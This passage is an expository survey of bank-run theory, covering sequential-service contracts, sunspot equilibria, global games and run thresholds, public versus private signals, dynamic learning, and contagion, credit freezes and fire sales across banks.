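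A bank that falls short of the ideal allocation need not suffer runs, however. Green and Lin, in *Diamond and Dybvig's Classic Theory of Financial Intermediation*, showed that a bank with a finite number of depositors can reach the efficient allocation as the only equilibrium, even though it must pay people in turn. In their model, every depositor contacts the bank and reports whether she wants her money now. The bank lowers later payments after each withdrawal and raises them after each decision to wait. Depositors also know roughly where they stand in the order. A patient depositor who is last waits, because nobody can withdraw after her and whatever the bank has left will grow if she leaves it there. The patient depositor before her can work this out and waits too, and the same reasoning applies to each patient depositor back to the front of the line.

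Peck and Shell (2003), in *Equilibrium Bank Runs*, restored the possibility of a run by assuming that depositors don't know their places in line. They also doubted that people would visit a bank just to say they didn't want to withdraw, so in their main model the bank sees only withdrawals. In their smallest example, two people deposit 3 each, each has a 50% chance of being impatient, and the investment earns 5%. The best contract pays 3.1481 to the first person who withdraws and 2.8519 to the second. If a patient depositor expects the other to withdraw, waiting yields 2.9945, while withdrawing yields either 3.1481 or 2.8519 with equal probability. Withdrawing therefore averages 3.0000, which is just enough to compensate for the risk. The margin is tiny, but Peck and Shell found the same pattern with 300 depositors and in a version where everyone reports to the bank.

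Runs can occur even when depositors know how many people have withdrawn before them. In *Optimal Banking Contracts and Financial Fragility*, Ennis and Keister (2015) give each depositor this information, so she knows exactly what the bank will offer her. The bank, however, cannot see who has decided to wait. It is therefore slow to recognise a run and keeps paying close to full value in the meantime, which gives people near the front of the queue a reason to run. Ennis and Keister interpret this research as showing that banks are fragile only if some payments respond weakly to the total demand for cash.

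All these contracts depend on the bank doing what it announced. In their earlier work on commitment, Ennis and Keister consider what a well-meaning authority would do once a run had started, in the simple case where everyone knows how many people need cash. After 25 withdrawals by a mixture of patient and impatient depositors, about 19 of the 75 people left need their money. Refusing them would be cruel and, by then, pointless, so the authority would rather pay them a reduced amount. Depositors can foresee this, so the threat of full suspension no longer deters them from running.

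Whether a run follows depends on how much depositors dislike risk. Diamond's bank would have 68 left for 75 people. If it scaled down both payments in proportion, the people in need would get about 1.16 and those who waited about 1.64. A patient depositor at the front who expected the run to stop there would not join it, because she would prefer 1.64 to 1.28. If depositors' relative risk aversion were 6 instead of Diamond's 2, they would want more insurance, and the best contract would pay 1.49 early and 1.67 late. After a first wave of withdrawals, the late payment would drop to about 1.40, so the patient depositor would do better to run and take 1.49. Ennis and Keister prove that such partial runs are possible when depositors are risk-averse enough. A run may stop after one wave or continue into another, with a more severe cut in payments each time, and can eventually involve nearly all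 depositors.

They compare this with Argentina in 2001. After a run in late November, the authorities suspended payments but let each depositor withdraw a fixed sum every week. Some depositors also obtained court orders for all their money. A substantial share of deposits left the banks after the suspension.

Huang (2024), in *Sophisticated banking contracts and fragility when withdrawal information is public*, considers a deposit contract written as a program on a public blockchain, which automatically adjusts each payment according to earlier decisions. Contracts that adjust payments in this way are rare in practice, possibly because depositors cannot verify the withdrawals a banker cites as grounds for paying them less. On a public blockchain they can verify them, and nobody can soften the contract's terms during a run. Depositors can also see each other's decisions.

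Letting depositors see each other's decisions can help prevent a run. In one of Huang's examples, with four depositors, the first two may both run if neither can see what the other does. If the second sees the first wait, she can have 1.28 now or at least 1.44 later, so she waits too. The first depositor can predict this, and waits so that the second will.

In another example, with six depositors, a run can still occur, but only because depositors take a decision to wait as a lie by someone who needs cash, even though such a liar would go without money just when she needed it. Huang proves that no run can occur if such beliefs are excluded and patient depositors strictly prefer to wait when everyone is honest. His table, simplified here, summarises the research on flexible contracts. "Runs possible" means that researchers have found cases with a run, not that every such bank has one.

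| What depositors can see | Needs are independent | Needs are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the queue | Runs possible | Runs possible |
| Their own place | No run | Runs possible |
| Their place and all earlier decisions | No run | No run, if beliefs are reasonable |

Huang's proviso matters because in Peck and Shell's two-person example, a patient depositor is exactly indifferent between waiting and withdrawing when the other is honest, so Huang's theorem does not apply to a contract like that one. In his model, depositors also act once each, in a fixed order, and make a visible choice even when they do nothing. An ordinary account holder who has not withdrawn by noon may still do so at one o'clock. However, Libich, Nguyen and Kiss, in *Running Out of Bank Runs*, let depositors change their minds after seeing what others have done, and find that this makes self-fulfilling runs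 less likely in some circumstances.

### Would anyone deposit?

If people knew that a run was coming, they would not deposit their money. Investing on their own would return at least 1 for certain, while a run on Diamond's bank would leave them with a gamble whose average return is 1. A complete theory therefore has to include the earlier stage at which people decide whether to deposit, which Peck and Shell call the pre-deposit game. A run that is certain cannot be part of an equilibrium of that game.

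Diamond and Dybvig replied that people would still deposit at least some of their wealth if the chance of a run were small enough. Nobody would deposit all of it if there were any chance of a run that left 22 people with nothing, because ending up with nothing is infinitely bad under Diamond's utility function.

Because Peck and Shell's contract always pays something, they could calculate how much risk a bank should accept. In their two-person example, expected welfare is 0.274 without a run and 0.005 with one, compared with 0.067 for people who invest alone. The bank can also choose a run-proof contract, which pays the first person 3.1463 instead of 3.1481 and gives welfare of 0.272. The riskier contract is better only if the probability of a run is below 0.88%.

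On these figures, depositors would prefer the risky bank to investing alone until the probability of a run reached about 77%. The bank's alternative, which sacrifices little, limits the risk well before depositors would refuse to take part. So in this example the pre-deposit game allows runs, but only rare ones, if banks choose their contracts as well as the theory assumes.

The switch to safety can also be gradual. Shell and Zhang's *Bank Runs* (2018), which analyzes the pre-deposit game, finds that in some cases the best contract becomes steadily more cautious as runs become more likely, until the bank adopts the run-proof one. *Extensions Based on the Original DD Environment* (2019) defends accepting some risk of a run by pointing out that people cross streets despite the danger and engineers do not build the safest bridge they can.

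### What a sunspot explains

For depositors to accept a small chance of a run, some event that they all observe after depositing must determine whether the run happens. Diamond and Dybvig suggested a bad earnings report, a run on another bank, a gloomy government forecast, "or even sunspots". The term "sunspot" now refers to any event unrelated to fundamentals that shifts everyone's expectations from one equilibrium to another. An earnings report is a sunspot only if it contains no news about the bank's fundamentals.

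In Peck and Shell's model, all depositors see the same random number between 0 and 1 after depositing. If it is below some value *s*, they all withdraw, and otherwise only the impatient do. Each depositor acts sensibly given what the others will do, and a run occurs with probability *s*. The bank must be unable to tell which numbers trigger a run, or it could write a contract that guarded against them.

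This explains how people can deposit willingly, knowing the odds of a run, and still all withdraw their money on the same morning, but it doesn't identify the event that triggers the run. After a run, someone can always find a rumour or a headline from the day before, but similar rumours and headlines appeared on many days when nobody ran. If the cause can be identified only afterwards, the explanation would have fitted any other day equally well. According to the lecture notes, the economist Gary Gorton criticised such a theory as "empirically vacuous and untestable".

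Gorton's charge is too harsh as a verdict on the whole model, but it is fair about the timing of runs. The model implies that a bank is not vulnerable to a self-fulfilling run if its assets would cover every deposit at once, or if its depositors are certain that it will suspend payments in time. Evidence could count against these predictions. To test a sunspot theory of when runs occur, though, a researcher would have to name the signal in advance and show that runs follow it when fundamentals have not changed.

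Peck and Shell do not explain the probability of a run, *s*. They take it as given and assume that it is the same for every contract under which a run is possible. They acknowledge that a run might be less likely if depositors had only a slight reason to join it, but their model does not determine how much less likely. When Diamond's bank raises its early payment from 1.1 to 1.28, its tipping point drops from 82% of depositors to 56%, so the bank is probably more fragile. Yet every equation in the model still holds if *s* is half a percent for both contracts, or zero for both.

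## How small uncertainty can select one outcome

The Diamond–Dybvig model does not determine the probability of a run, partly because everyone in it knows the bank's fundamentals exactly and knows that everyone else does too. In the 1990s game theorists found that relaxing this assumption slightly can remove the indeterminacy. If each creditor observes the fundamentals with her own small error, there may be only one equilibrium, in which a run occurs whenever the fundamentals are below a certain level.

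Carlsson and van Damme (1993) introduced this idea in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with some noise. Carlsson and van Damme proved that in games with two players and two actions, players must choose the risk-dominant action as the noise shrinks towards zero.

In the first creditors' game, each creditor got 12 if both stayed, but withdrawing paid more on average if the other was equally likely to stay or withdraw. Suppose each creditor is now slightly unsure what the asset will pay, and both thought beforehand that it might pay less than 20, in which case withdrawing is better whatever the other does. Then both withdraw, however small the errors in their estimates. The asset would have to pay at least 26, instead of the 24 it pays in that game, before both could stay.

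### Working inwards from the extremes

Suppose a bank has a very large number of small creditors. A creditor who runs gets her money back, which counts as a payoff of 0. Staying costs her *c*, perhaps the safe return she gives up elsewhere, and earns her *b* if the bank survives. The bank fails if the share of creditors who run exceeds θ. With *c* = 4 and *b* = 10, staying yields 6 if the bank survives and −4 if it fails, so a creditor stays only if she puts the chance of survival at 40% or more.

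If everyone knows θ, everyone runs when it is below 0, because the bank fails even if nobody runs. Everyone stays when θ is 1 or above, because the bank survives even if everyone runs. In between, there is one equilibrium in which everyone stays and another in which everyone runs.

Now suppose each creditor gets a private reading of θ that may be off by up to 0.05 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. Before seeing it, she has no reason to expect one value of θ more than another.

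A creditor with a reading of −0.02 thinks θ lies between −0.07 and 0.03. Even if nobody else runs, the bank has only a 30% chance of surviving, so she runs. Anyone with a reading below −0.01 runs for the same reason.

Creditors with slightly higher readings can work this out. If everyone with a reading below −0.01 runs, the bank fails unless θ is at least 0.036, so it makes sense to run on any reading below 0.026. If those creditors run too, the bank fails unless θ is at least 0.069, and so on. Each round assumes that only creditors already shown to have no better choice will run, which is the assumption most favourable to staying.

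The same reasoning works downwards from the highest readings. A creditor with a reading above 0.99 stays even if she expects everyone else to run. If all those creditors stay, the bank survives whenever θ is at least 0.945, so creditors with readings above 0.935 stay too, and so on.

| Rounds of reasoning | Bank certain to fail below | Bank certain to survive above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.945 |
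| 10 | 0.246 | 0.631 |
| 50 | 0.397 | 0.405 |

The two limits meet at 0.4. Creditors run if their reading is below 0.39 and stay if it is above, and the bank fails if θ is below the run threshold, θ\* = 0.4.

As in any supermodular game, the two sequences lead to the highest and lowest equilibria. Here the private errors make these the same equilibrium.

The extreme states can be unlikely, but creditors must think them possible. If everyone knew that θ was above 0, and knew that the others knew it, the reasoning from below could not start.

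### Why the threshold is *c*/*b*

A shorter way to find the threshold is to consider the marginal creditor, whose reading of 0.39 leaves her indifferent between running and staying. She thinks θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.44. Everyone else runs if θ is 0.34, because their readings are all below hers, and nobody else runs if it is 0.44, because their readings are all above hers. Between these values, the share of runners falls in a straight line as θ rises, so she regards every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

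Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, show that this does not depend on the shape of the error distribution. A creditor can use her reading to estimate roughly how strong the bank is. But if she began with no view about θ, she cannot infer from it whether she is more or less optimistic than other creditors, so she is as likely to be among the least optimistic as among the most.

When θ is exactly at the threshold, the share of runners is just enough to bring the bank down, so it equals θ\*. The bank survives if the share is no higher than that. Since the marginal creditor thinks every share equally likely, she puts the probability of survival at θ\*. She is indifferent, so what she expects to earn by staying must equal what staying costs:

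*b*θ\* = *c*, and therefore θ\* = *c*/*b*.

If creditors did begin with some view about θ, this result holds approximately when their errors are small.

Fifty rounds of reasoning is a lot to expect of a depositor, and smaller errors require even more. With errors of at most 0.005, ten rounds raise the lower limit only to 0.038. But creditors can reach the same decision without these rounds. Morris and Shin point out that a creditor need only estimate θ from her own reading, treat every share of runners as equally likely, and choose the better action. If she is far from the margin, that belief about the others is wrong, but she still chooses the right action.

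### Panic runs with only one equilibrium

| Fundamentals | If everyone knows θ | With small private errors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Crisis | Crisis |
| 0 to 0.4 | Crisis or no crisis | Crisis |
| 0.4 to 1 | Crisis or no crisis | No crisis |
| 1 or above | No crisis | No crisis |

Panic runs can still happen when the equilibrium is unique. If θ is 0.3, everyone's reading is between 0.25 and 0.35, so every creditor knows that if they all stayed, the bank would survive and each of them would gain 6, yet they all run. If θ is between 0.4 and 1, a run by everyone would bring the bank down, but nobody runs.

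The run at 0.3 is not strictly a coordination failure, because the game with private errors has no better equilibrium. It is also not a prisoner's dilemma, in which creditors would run even if they were sure that the others would stay. Here they run because they cannot be sure.

*Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) traces this to a lack of common knowledge. With errors of up to 0.05, a creditor knows that θ is at least 0 if her reading is at least 0.05. Other creditors' readings may be 0.1 lower than hers, so she knows that they all know it only if her own is at least 0.15. Each further layer of knowledge requires another 0.1. At θ = 0.3, everyone knows that everyone knows that everyone knows that the bank could survive, but the next layer is missing. Smaller errors add more layers, but never the infinite number that common knowledge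 requires, so even a rumour that nobody believes can set off a crisis.

Their model concerns speculators who can sell a currency that the government has promised to hold at a fixed rate. They wanted to explain why attacks happen when they do, which a theory with two equilibria does not explain. By most accounts, the European exchange rate system had been vulnerable for at least two years before its crisis in the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before its own crisis.

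When errors are very small, the marginal speculator in the model gives the government an even chance of holding out. Speculators therefore attack only if the currency would fall by at least twice the cost of selling it. If selling costs 1 and the currency would fall by 1.5, they don't attack, even though a successful attack would be profitable.

A single threshold also makes it possible to predict the effect of a change in payoffs. If the cost of staying with the bank rises from 4 to 5, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and banks with θ between those values now fail even though their θ has not changed. Sunspots also no longer determine the outcome. In *Speculative Attacks*, Heinemann and Illing (2000) found that the currency game still has a unique equilibrium even if speculators can condition their behaviour on sunspots.

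Panics should also be more common at weak banks. Morris and Shin (2001), in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, argue that people are pessimistic about one another's beliefs exactly when fundamentals are poor. So a correlation between bad fundamentals and runs is not evidence against self-fulfilling beliefs.

With more than two actions, the selection is less reliable. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that games of strategic complements with any number of players and actions still have a unique outcome as the noise vanishes. But that outcome may depend on fine details of the noise, which nobody is likely to know for real creditors.

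### The deposit contract again

In this simple game, running never becomes less attractive as more people run. In Diamond's bank, it does once the money has run out, so the elimination argument doesn't apply directly. Rochet and Vives avoided this problem by assuming that fund managers, whose incentives don't reverse in this way, decide for the depositors.

Goldstein and Pauzner's *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* keeps the ordinary deposit contract in a version of the Diamond–Dybvig model where the long-term investment may pay nothing. The investment's chance of success rises with the state of the economy, θ, which each depositor observes with a small error. The analysis relies on one-sided complementarity, a weaker property than full strategic complementarity. While waiting is the better choice, each further withdrawal makes it less attractive. Once withdrawing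 is better, further withdrawals may weaken the incentive to withdraw, but they never make waiting the better choice again.

Suppose all patient depositors run when their readings fall below some threshold. When θ is low, they all run, and waiting is worse than withdrawing. As θ rises and the run shrinks, waiting at first becomes even worse by comparison, because those who withdraw are more likely to be paid. As θ rises further, waiting improves until it is better than withdrawing, and it remains better from then on.

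A depositor whose reading is exactly at the threshold averages her payoffs over the values of θ consistent with that reading, and finds waiting and withdrawing equally good. With a slightly lower reading, the range of possible values shifts down, losing some at the top, where waiting was better, and gaining some at the bottom, where it was worse, so she runs. The dip in the advantage of waiting in the middle of the range doesn't change this result, because waiting overtakes withdrawing only once as θ rises.

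Goldstein and Pauzner also had to rule out equilibria without a single threshold, in which depositors might run on middling readings but stay on worse ones. To do so, they assumed that every error within a fixed range is equally likely. Morris and Shin extended the argument for the single threshold to many other kinds of error, but did not know whether the equilibria without one could be ruled out in those cases.

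The proof needs some values of θ at which nobody would run. Goldstein and Pauzner assume that when prospects are extremely good, the bank's investment pays its full return even if liquidated early. They also suggest that an outside buyer might take over such a bank, though they concede this is less plausible if the bank represents the whole world economy.

In this model the bank's own contract determines how likely a run is. The higher the early payment, the higher the run threshold. Their formula can be applied to Diamond's bank, where a quarter of depositors are impatient and a successful investment returns 2. Leaving out risk aversion to keep the arithmetic simple, the results for very small errors are:

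| Early payment | Patient depositors run if the chance of success is below |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% |
| 1.05 | 66% |
| 1.10 | 80% |
| 1.15 | 95% |

If the bank pays 1 for early withdrawal, depositors run only when the investment is worth more liquidated than kept. If it pays 1.10, a patient depositor who expected only the impatient to withdraw would wait as long as the investment's chance of success was above 57%. Runs that occur when that chance is between 57% and 80% are therefore due to fear that other patient depositors will withdraw.

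Diamond's payment of 1.28 does not appear in the table because no chance of success is high enough to make waiting worthwhile for a depositor who treats every possible number of runners as equally likely. Even if success is certain, this depositor expects 0.89 from waiting and 1.24 from withdrawing. The contract that is best when nobody panics would therefore cause a run in all but the extremely good states.

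Goldstein and Pauzner conclude that banks should still offer some insurance, though less than in the original model. Raising the early payment slightly above 1 gives impatient depositors a real benefit. The additional runs it causes occur only when the investment was barely worth keeping, so the losses from them are small. This holds as long as keeping the investment to the end is usually efficient. When choosing the contract, a bank in this model can take into account the probability of a run, which Peck and Shell had to treat as given.

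### News that everyone sees

These results assume that creditors learn about the bank mainly from private sources. In practice they also read the same newspapers and official reports. *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2019) lists Hellwig (2002) among several papers showing that public signals can bring back multiple equilibria.

Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices*, give the exact condition for the simple game. Suppose that private and public signals both have normally distributed errors, with standard deviations σ<sub>private</sub> and σ<sub>public</sub>. The equilibrium is unique, whatever the public signal turns out to be, only if

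σ<sub>private</sub> ≤ √(2π) × σ<sub>public</sub>², or about 2.5 × σ<sub>public</sub>².

If a public report on the bank has a standard deviation of 0.2, private errors must have a standard deviation of 0.10 or less for there to be a single outcome. If the report's standard deviation is 0.1, that limit falls to 0.025. So if the public report becomes twice as accurate, private information must become four times as accurate.

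Public news has a large effect even when the equilibrium is unique. Suppose the error in a public report has a standard deviation of 0.2, the errors in private signals have a standard deviation of 0.05, and *c*/*b* is still 0.4. The run threshold is 0.59 if the reported θ is 0.2, and 0.24 if it is 0.6. A bank whose true θ is 0.4 therefore fails in the first case and survives in the second.

Yet the difference between the two reports changes a creditor's own estimate of θ by only about 0.02, because her private information is much better. The report matters mainly because she knows everyone else has read it. Morris and Shin (2001) suggest looking for this effect in data, where public signals should appear to have too much influence on outcomes even after researchers account for the realized fundamentals.

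If private errors and the report's error both have a standard deviation of 0.2, the equilibrium is no longer unique. After a report of 0.4, the run threshold could be about 0.01, 0.44 or 0.996, so almost any bank with θ between 0 and 1 could either fail or survive.

This complicates Morris and Shin's advice, drawn from their currency model, that authorities should calm markets with prominent public announcements. If an announcement makes θ common knowledge, a bank with θ = 0.3 that was certain to fail may survive. But a bank with θ = 0.6, which was safe while creditors relied on private information, becomes vulnerable to a run.

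More accurate private information does not necessarily leave a single equilibrium, because markets make some of that information public. In Angeletos and Werning's model, people trade an asset before deciding whether to run. The more accurate their private information, the more they trade on it, and the more the price reveals about the fundamentals. In their main version, the price becomes so informative that multiple equilibria are certain to return once private errors are small enough. Their examples of such public indicators are bank deposits and the forward price of the peso in Argentina in 2001, which deteriorated steadily for months while the press and investors followed both closely.

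This is a serious objection to the original result, because with an informative market price there are several equilibria, instead of one, in the limit where private errors disappear. The single threshold is therefore most credible for institutions whose debts and assets have no closely watched price.

### Watching the queue

Creditors may also see what other creditors are doing, for example by seeing a queue. Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2021), in *Observing Actions in Global Games*, find that these private observations allow multiple equilibria if they are precise enough, whereas other private information favours a single equilibrium.

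Suppose each depositor estimates the share of people in the queue with an error of less than one half, and that everyone queues if θ is below 0.7 and nobody does otherwise. Every estimate is then above one half if the queue is full and below one half if it is empty, so each depositor can tell which case she is in and does best to do what the others are doing. The same argument works for any other threshold between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many equilibria.

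In another version, each depositor sees only how far the run exceeds the bank's strength, with a normally distributed error. Several equilibria are possible if the error's standard deviation is below about 0.4, on a scale where the whole population counts as 1, so depositors' observations don't have to be very accurate.

The result depends on people being able to change their decision after seeing what others do. Grafenhofer and Kuhle model a crowd that gathers before the bank opens, when people can still join or leave. If early withdrawals are final, watching them is equivalent to learning about the fundamentals, and accurate private information again leads to one equilibrium. Their model therefore suits a queue outside a closed branch better than transfers made one by one during the day.

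### Repeated runs and the speed of learning

A bank that survives one run may face another. In *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007) let players attack repeatedly and learn over time. Multiple equilibria can then exist, even under information assumptions that guarantee a single equilibrium when players can attack only once. Fundamentals may predict whether the institution eventually falls, but not when, or after how many attacks. Periods in which no attack is possible can alternate with periods in which a large one can occur, even though the fundamentals never change.

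Their earlier working paper, *Information Dynamics and Equilibrium Multiplicity in Global Games of Regime Change* (2004), attributes this to new information combined with the knowledge that the institution has survived so far. In the simple game, a bank that survives a first run must have a θ of at least 0.4, and everyone knows it. Nobody can then believe the bank would fail without a run, so the elimination from below cannot start, and "nobody runs" becomes an equilibrium. New private information can later make a run possible as well.

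*Inertial Coordination Games* (Koh, Li and Uzui, 2025) reaches a more definite conclusion by adding a delay. In the model, a depositor's gain from staying depends on how many others stayed in the previous period, and she learns a little more about the bank each period. Only one path is possible from any starting point, but where it leads can depend on how quickly depositors learn.

Suppose that withdrawing pays 1, and staying pays θ plus the share of depositors who stayed last period. If half stayed, staying is better when θ is above 0.5, so 0.5 is the risk-dominance threshold. Now a scare hits a bank whose θ is 0.6, and only 30% of depositors stay. If depositors learn θ slowly, the scare fades and they all eventually return, because 0.6 is above 0.5. If they learn θ almost at once, they can all see that staying now pays only 0.9, so they leave. This makes staying even worse in the next period,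 and the run continues.

Learning is slow if precision, the inverse of the variance of a depositor's remaining error, grows more slowly than the square of the time elapsed, and fast if it grows more quickly. After the scare, depositors stay only if their estimate of θ is above 0.7. This cutoff then moves towards 0.5 in steps roughly proportional to their remaining uncertainty. The steps add up to the whole distance if uncertainty falls slowly, but if it falls quickly, they soon become tiny and the cutoff stops short of 0.5.

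A depositor who receives one signal of the same accuracy each day learns slowly, because the precision of her information grows in proportion to time. Depositors learn faster if they meet at random and share everything they know, since each meeting doubles their precision.

The original global game is a special case in which everyone gets one signal and then learns nothing more. When depositors act repeatedly and respond only to what they believe happened last period, each period replaces one round of elimination. The run spreads or fades over fifty periods, without depositors having to think through fifty layers of reasoning. This is a more believable account of how creditors might arrive at the run threshold, but it applies only when learning is slow.

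Koh and colleagues also allow depositors to receive noisy private signals of how many people withdrew in the previous period. These signals only speed up learning, and the path stays unique. Grafenhofer and Kuhle's depositors see a queue that is still forming and respond to it immediately, so several outcomes remain possible. For a bank with a given θ, the outcome may therefore depend on whether depositors are watching past withdrawals or trying to judge who is about to withdraw.

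## How banks reinforce one another during a crisis

The runs described so far involve a single bank, or one bank that represents the whole industry. In a crisis, banks also affect each other, because they sell assets in the same markets, lend to firms that depend on one another, and exchange large payments every day. When one bank sells assets, lends less or delays payments, it can give other banks reason to do the same, or sometimes the opposite.

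### Runs that spread through prices

When creditors withdraw from a bank, it sells assets, which lowers the price for every other bank that has to sell. *Bank Heterogeneity and Financial Stability* (Goldstein, Kopytov and colleagues, 2023) models many banks whose creditors can foresee this. Each creditor can either withdraw the 1 unit they put in or wait and share what their bank has left. All the banks sell to the same outside buyers, who find each further purchase harder to finance. The discount at which banks sell therefore depends on total withdrawals across all banks, and no bank is large enough to affect it alone.

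Suppose one bank's assets will eventually return 1.05 for each 1 invested. Its creditors receive the following if they stay:

| Share of this bank's creditors who withdraw | Assets sell at full value | Assets sell at 20% below value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 0.85 |

If the other banks aren't selling, this bank's creditors have no reason to fear one another's withdrawals. Those who leave take only 1 each, and the return they give up goes to those who stay. If the bank has to sell at a 20% discount, staying becomes worse than withdrawing once more than a fifth of the creditors have left. The discount costs each remaining creditor 0.06 if 20% withdraw and 0.25 if half do, because the bank has more to sell.

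The complementarity among one bank's creditors and the complementarity across banks strengthen each other. When creditors withdraw from other banks, those banks sell assets, and the discount on asset sales deepens. Withdrawals from any one bank then do more damage to the creditors who stay, which gives them more reason to leave. When creditors of many banks withdraw for this reason, banks sell more assets and the discount deepens again.

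Goldstein and colleagues model how banks reinforce one another as a global game about the average return on banks' assets. In one of their illustrations, 55% of creditors are able to run, and a run on every bank lowers asset prices by 23%. Their formulas imply that runs occur when the average return is below 5.2%. If the fall in asset prices always stayed at its average level, this threshold would be 3.1%. The threshold is higher because asset prices are lowest when creditors' own bank is selling most.

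Buyers with plenty of cash weaken this effect, and so does insured or long-term funding.

### Why differences between banks can help

Suppose now that half the banks turn out to be strong, with returns above the average, and the other half weak, with returns below it by the same amount. Creditors know which kind of bank they have lent to. In the same illustration, the run thresholds are:

| Distance of each bank's return from the average | Strong banks: runs if the average return is below | Weak banks: runs if the average return is below |
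|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 2.9 points | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 5 points | 2.0% | 6.3% |

A moderate difference in strength between banks makes even the weak banks safer. A creditor on the verge of running at a weak bank expects the strong banks to be selling less, so she expects a smaller discount on asset sales. A creditor in the same position at a strong bank expects a large discount, because she thinks the weak banks are in deeper trouble than her own.

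As the difference between strong and weak banks grows, creditors of strong banks expect a larger discount on asset sales, and creditors of weak banks expect a smaller one. But weak banks have more withdrawals to meet, so the smaller discount helps their creditors more than the larger one hurts creditors of strong banks. Runs on weak banks become less likely, which protects the price at which strong banks could sell their assets. When creditors' errors are tiny, both kinds of bank have almost the same threshold for a run, and both benefit.

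This stops at a difference of about 2.9 points. By then, creditors on the verge of leaving a strong bank are certain that everyone who can leave the weak banks is doing so, while those on the verge of leaving a weak bank are certain that nobody is leaving the strong ones. Widening the difference further can't change these expectations, so it only makes strong banks stronger and weak banks weaker. Beyond about 3.9 points, weak banks are more fragile than they would be if all banks were alike.

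The result also depends on the two complementarities reinforcing each other. If withdrawals from other banks hurt a creditor by the same amount however many people left her own bank, differences between banks would not affect the threshold. Goldstein and colleagues cite one supporting study, by Huang, Zhou and Zhu (2009), which found that individual large American banks had higher default probabilities when their assets were more correlated with one another. That fits the model, but a general downturn could raise both the correlation and the default probabilities.

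Ring-fencing separates parts of a bank, for instance by splitting a lender with mortgages in New York and San Francisco into one bank for each city. In the model, this helps only if the new banks' returns differ, because identical banks would still sell assets to the same buyers.

Disclosure works by helping creditors tell strong banks from weak ones. If their information is right 75% of the time, they behave as if the difference between the banks were half its true size. Here, disclosure protects weak banks, up to the same limit, because their creditors learn that they have less to fear from sales by strong banks. Other researchers had warned that disclosure could bring down weak banks by exposing them.

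The government can also buy assets from any bank that wants to sell. This supports prices for all banks but helps strong banks most, because they come under pressure only when the market is at its worst, so it also makes banks more different from one another. In a calibration to American banks in 2007–08, purchases worth 1% of bank assets lower the yearly chance of a systemic run from 2% to 1%. With the difference between banks held fixed, the chance falls to 1.13%, so about seven-eighths of the benefit comes from supporting prices directly. The calibration assumes that average returns vary little from year to year, which makes the probability of a run very sensitive to small changes in the threshold.

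Ahnert and Nelson (2012), in *Systemic Liquidity Requirements*, study two banks that diversify by investing in each other's regions. This makes each bank less likely to suffer a run on its own, but a run on one can now start a run on the other. The banks also hold too little cash, since neither takes into account the protection its cash gives the other's creditors.

Failures can also spread in only one direction. *Financial Contagion through Capital Connections* (Dasgupta, 2000) describes how a bank's failure makes a run on its creditor bank more likely, while the creditor's failure does not endanger the debtor. This fits the American panic of 1907, which began in New York, where country banks kept deposits, and then moved inland. Such a chain can be very destructive, but it lacks the feedback that builds up between banks selling assets in the same market.

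### Lending only if others lend

Banks can also harm one another by refusing to lend. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Market Freezes* (Bebchuk and Goldstein, 2010) describes this as a run by banks on the rest of the economy. Firms buy from one another and sell to one another's employees, so a loan to one firm is safer if other firms can borrow too.

Suppose each dollar lent repays 1.10 if the strength of the economy, θ, plus the share of bank capital that banks lend is at least 1, and repays nothing otherwise. A bank can instead earn a guaranteed 1.02 per dollar at the central bank. If θ is 0.5 and every bank lends, each gets 1.10 per dollar. If only one bank lends, it loses everything it lent. When all banks know that θ is 0.5, there is one equilibrium in which they all lend and another in which none do.

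If each bank sees θ with a small private error, the marginal bank considers it equally likely that any share of the other banks will lend, as the marginal creditor did in the bank run. It lends only if the chance of success is at least 1.02/1.10, or 93%, so lending stops whenever θ is below 0.93, even though lending would be profitable for every θ above 0 if all the banks lent.

This freeze is so extensive partly because banks recover nothing from failed loans. If they recovered 0.90, they would need only a 60% chance of success to lend, and lending would stop only when θ was below 0.6.

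Lower interest rates help only a little in this example. If failed loans again repay nothing, cutting the return banks earn at the central bank from 2% to zero lowers the threshold only from 0.93 to 0.91. Banks that fear losing the whole loan will not lend just to avoid earning nothing on cash.

Losses at banks make a freeze more likely even if the economy is no weaker. If banks have lost 30% of their capital and the interest rate is zero, the threshold the economy must exceed to avoid a freeze rises from 0.91 to 0.94. Each bank then doubts that the others can lend enough, and may hold back the capital it still has. Giving banks a tenth of their original capital lowers the threshold only to 0.93, because the banks may not lend the money. If the government instead lends the same amount directly to firms, the threshold falls to 0.84, because banks know that those loans will be made. But the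 government is worse than banks at telling good projects from bad ones, and the comparison assumes that even firms with bad projects help other firms by buying from them.

Concentrating capital in fewer banks would also weaken the effect. A single bank that held all the capital would not need to guess what other banks would do, which Bebchuk and Goldstein count as an advantage of large institutions.

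To distinguish such a credit freeze from a shortage of good projects, researchers would have to compare similar borrowers whose customers and suppliers had different access to credit.

### Holding cash for a fire sale

Banks may also hoard cash because they expect securities to become cheap. In *Fear of fire sales, illiquidity seeking, and credit freezes* (Diamond and Rajan, 2009), some banks may later face withdrawals that force them to sell securities to a limited group of expert buyers.

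Suppose there is a 20% chance that withdrawals will force a fire sale, in which securities that will eventually pay 1 would sell for 0.50. A buyer who keeps 1 in cash can double it in a fire sale and otherwise still has 1, so she ends up with 1.20 on average. She therefore won't make a loan that returns less than 20%, no matter how sound the borrower is, and she won't pay more than 0.83 for the securities today.

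The weak banks could avoid the danger by selling early, but their owners may not want to. Suppose a bank has securities that will pay 100 and debts of 90, and its creditors might withdraw 40. If the bank waits and the creditors withdraw, it must sell securities that would have paid 80 to raise the 40. Its remaining securities will pay only 20, and it still owes 50, so it fails. If it sells at today's price instead, it can raise the 40 by selling securities that would have paid 48. It then survives whether or not the creditors withdraw, with 2 left for its owners.

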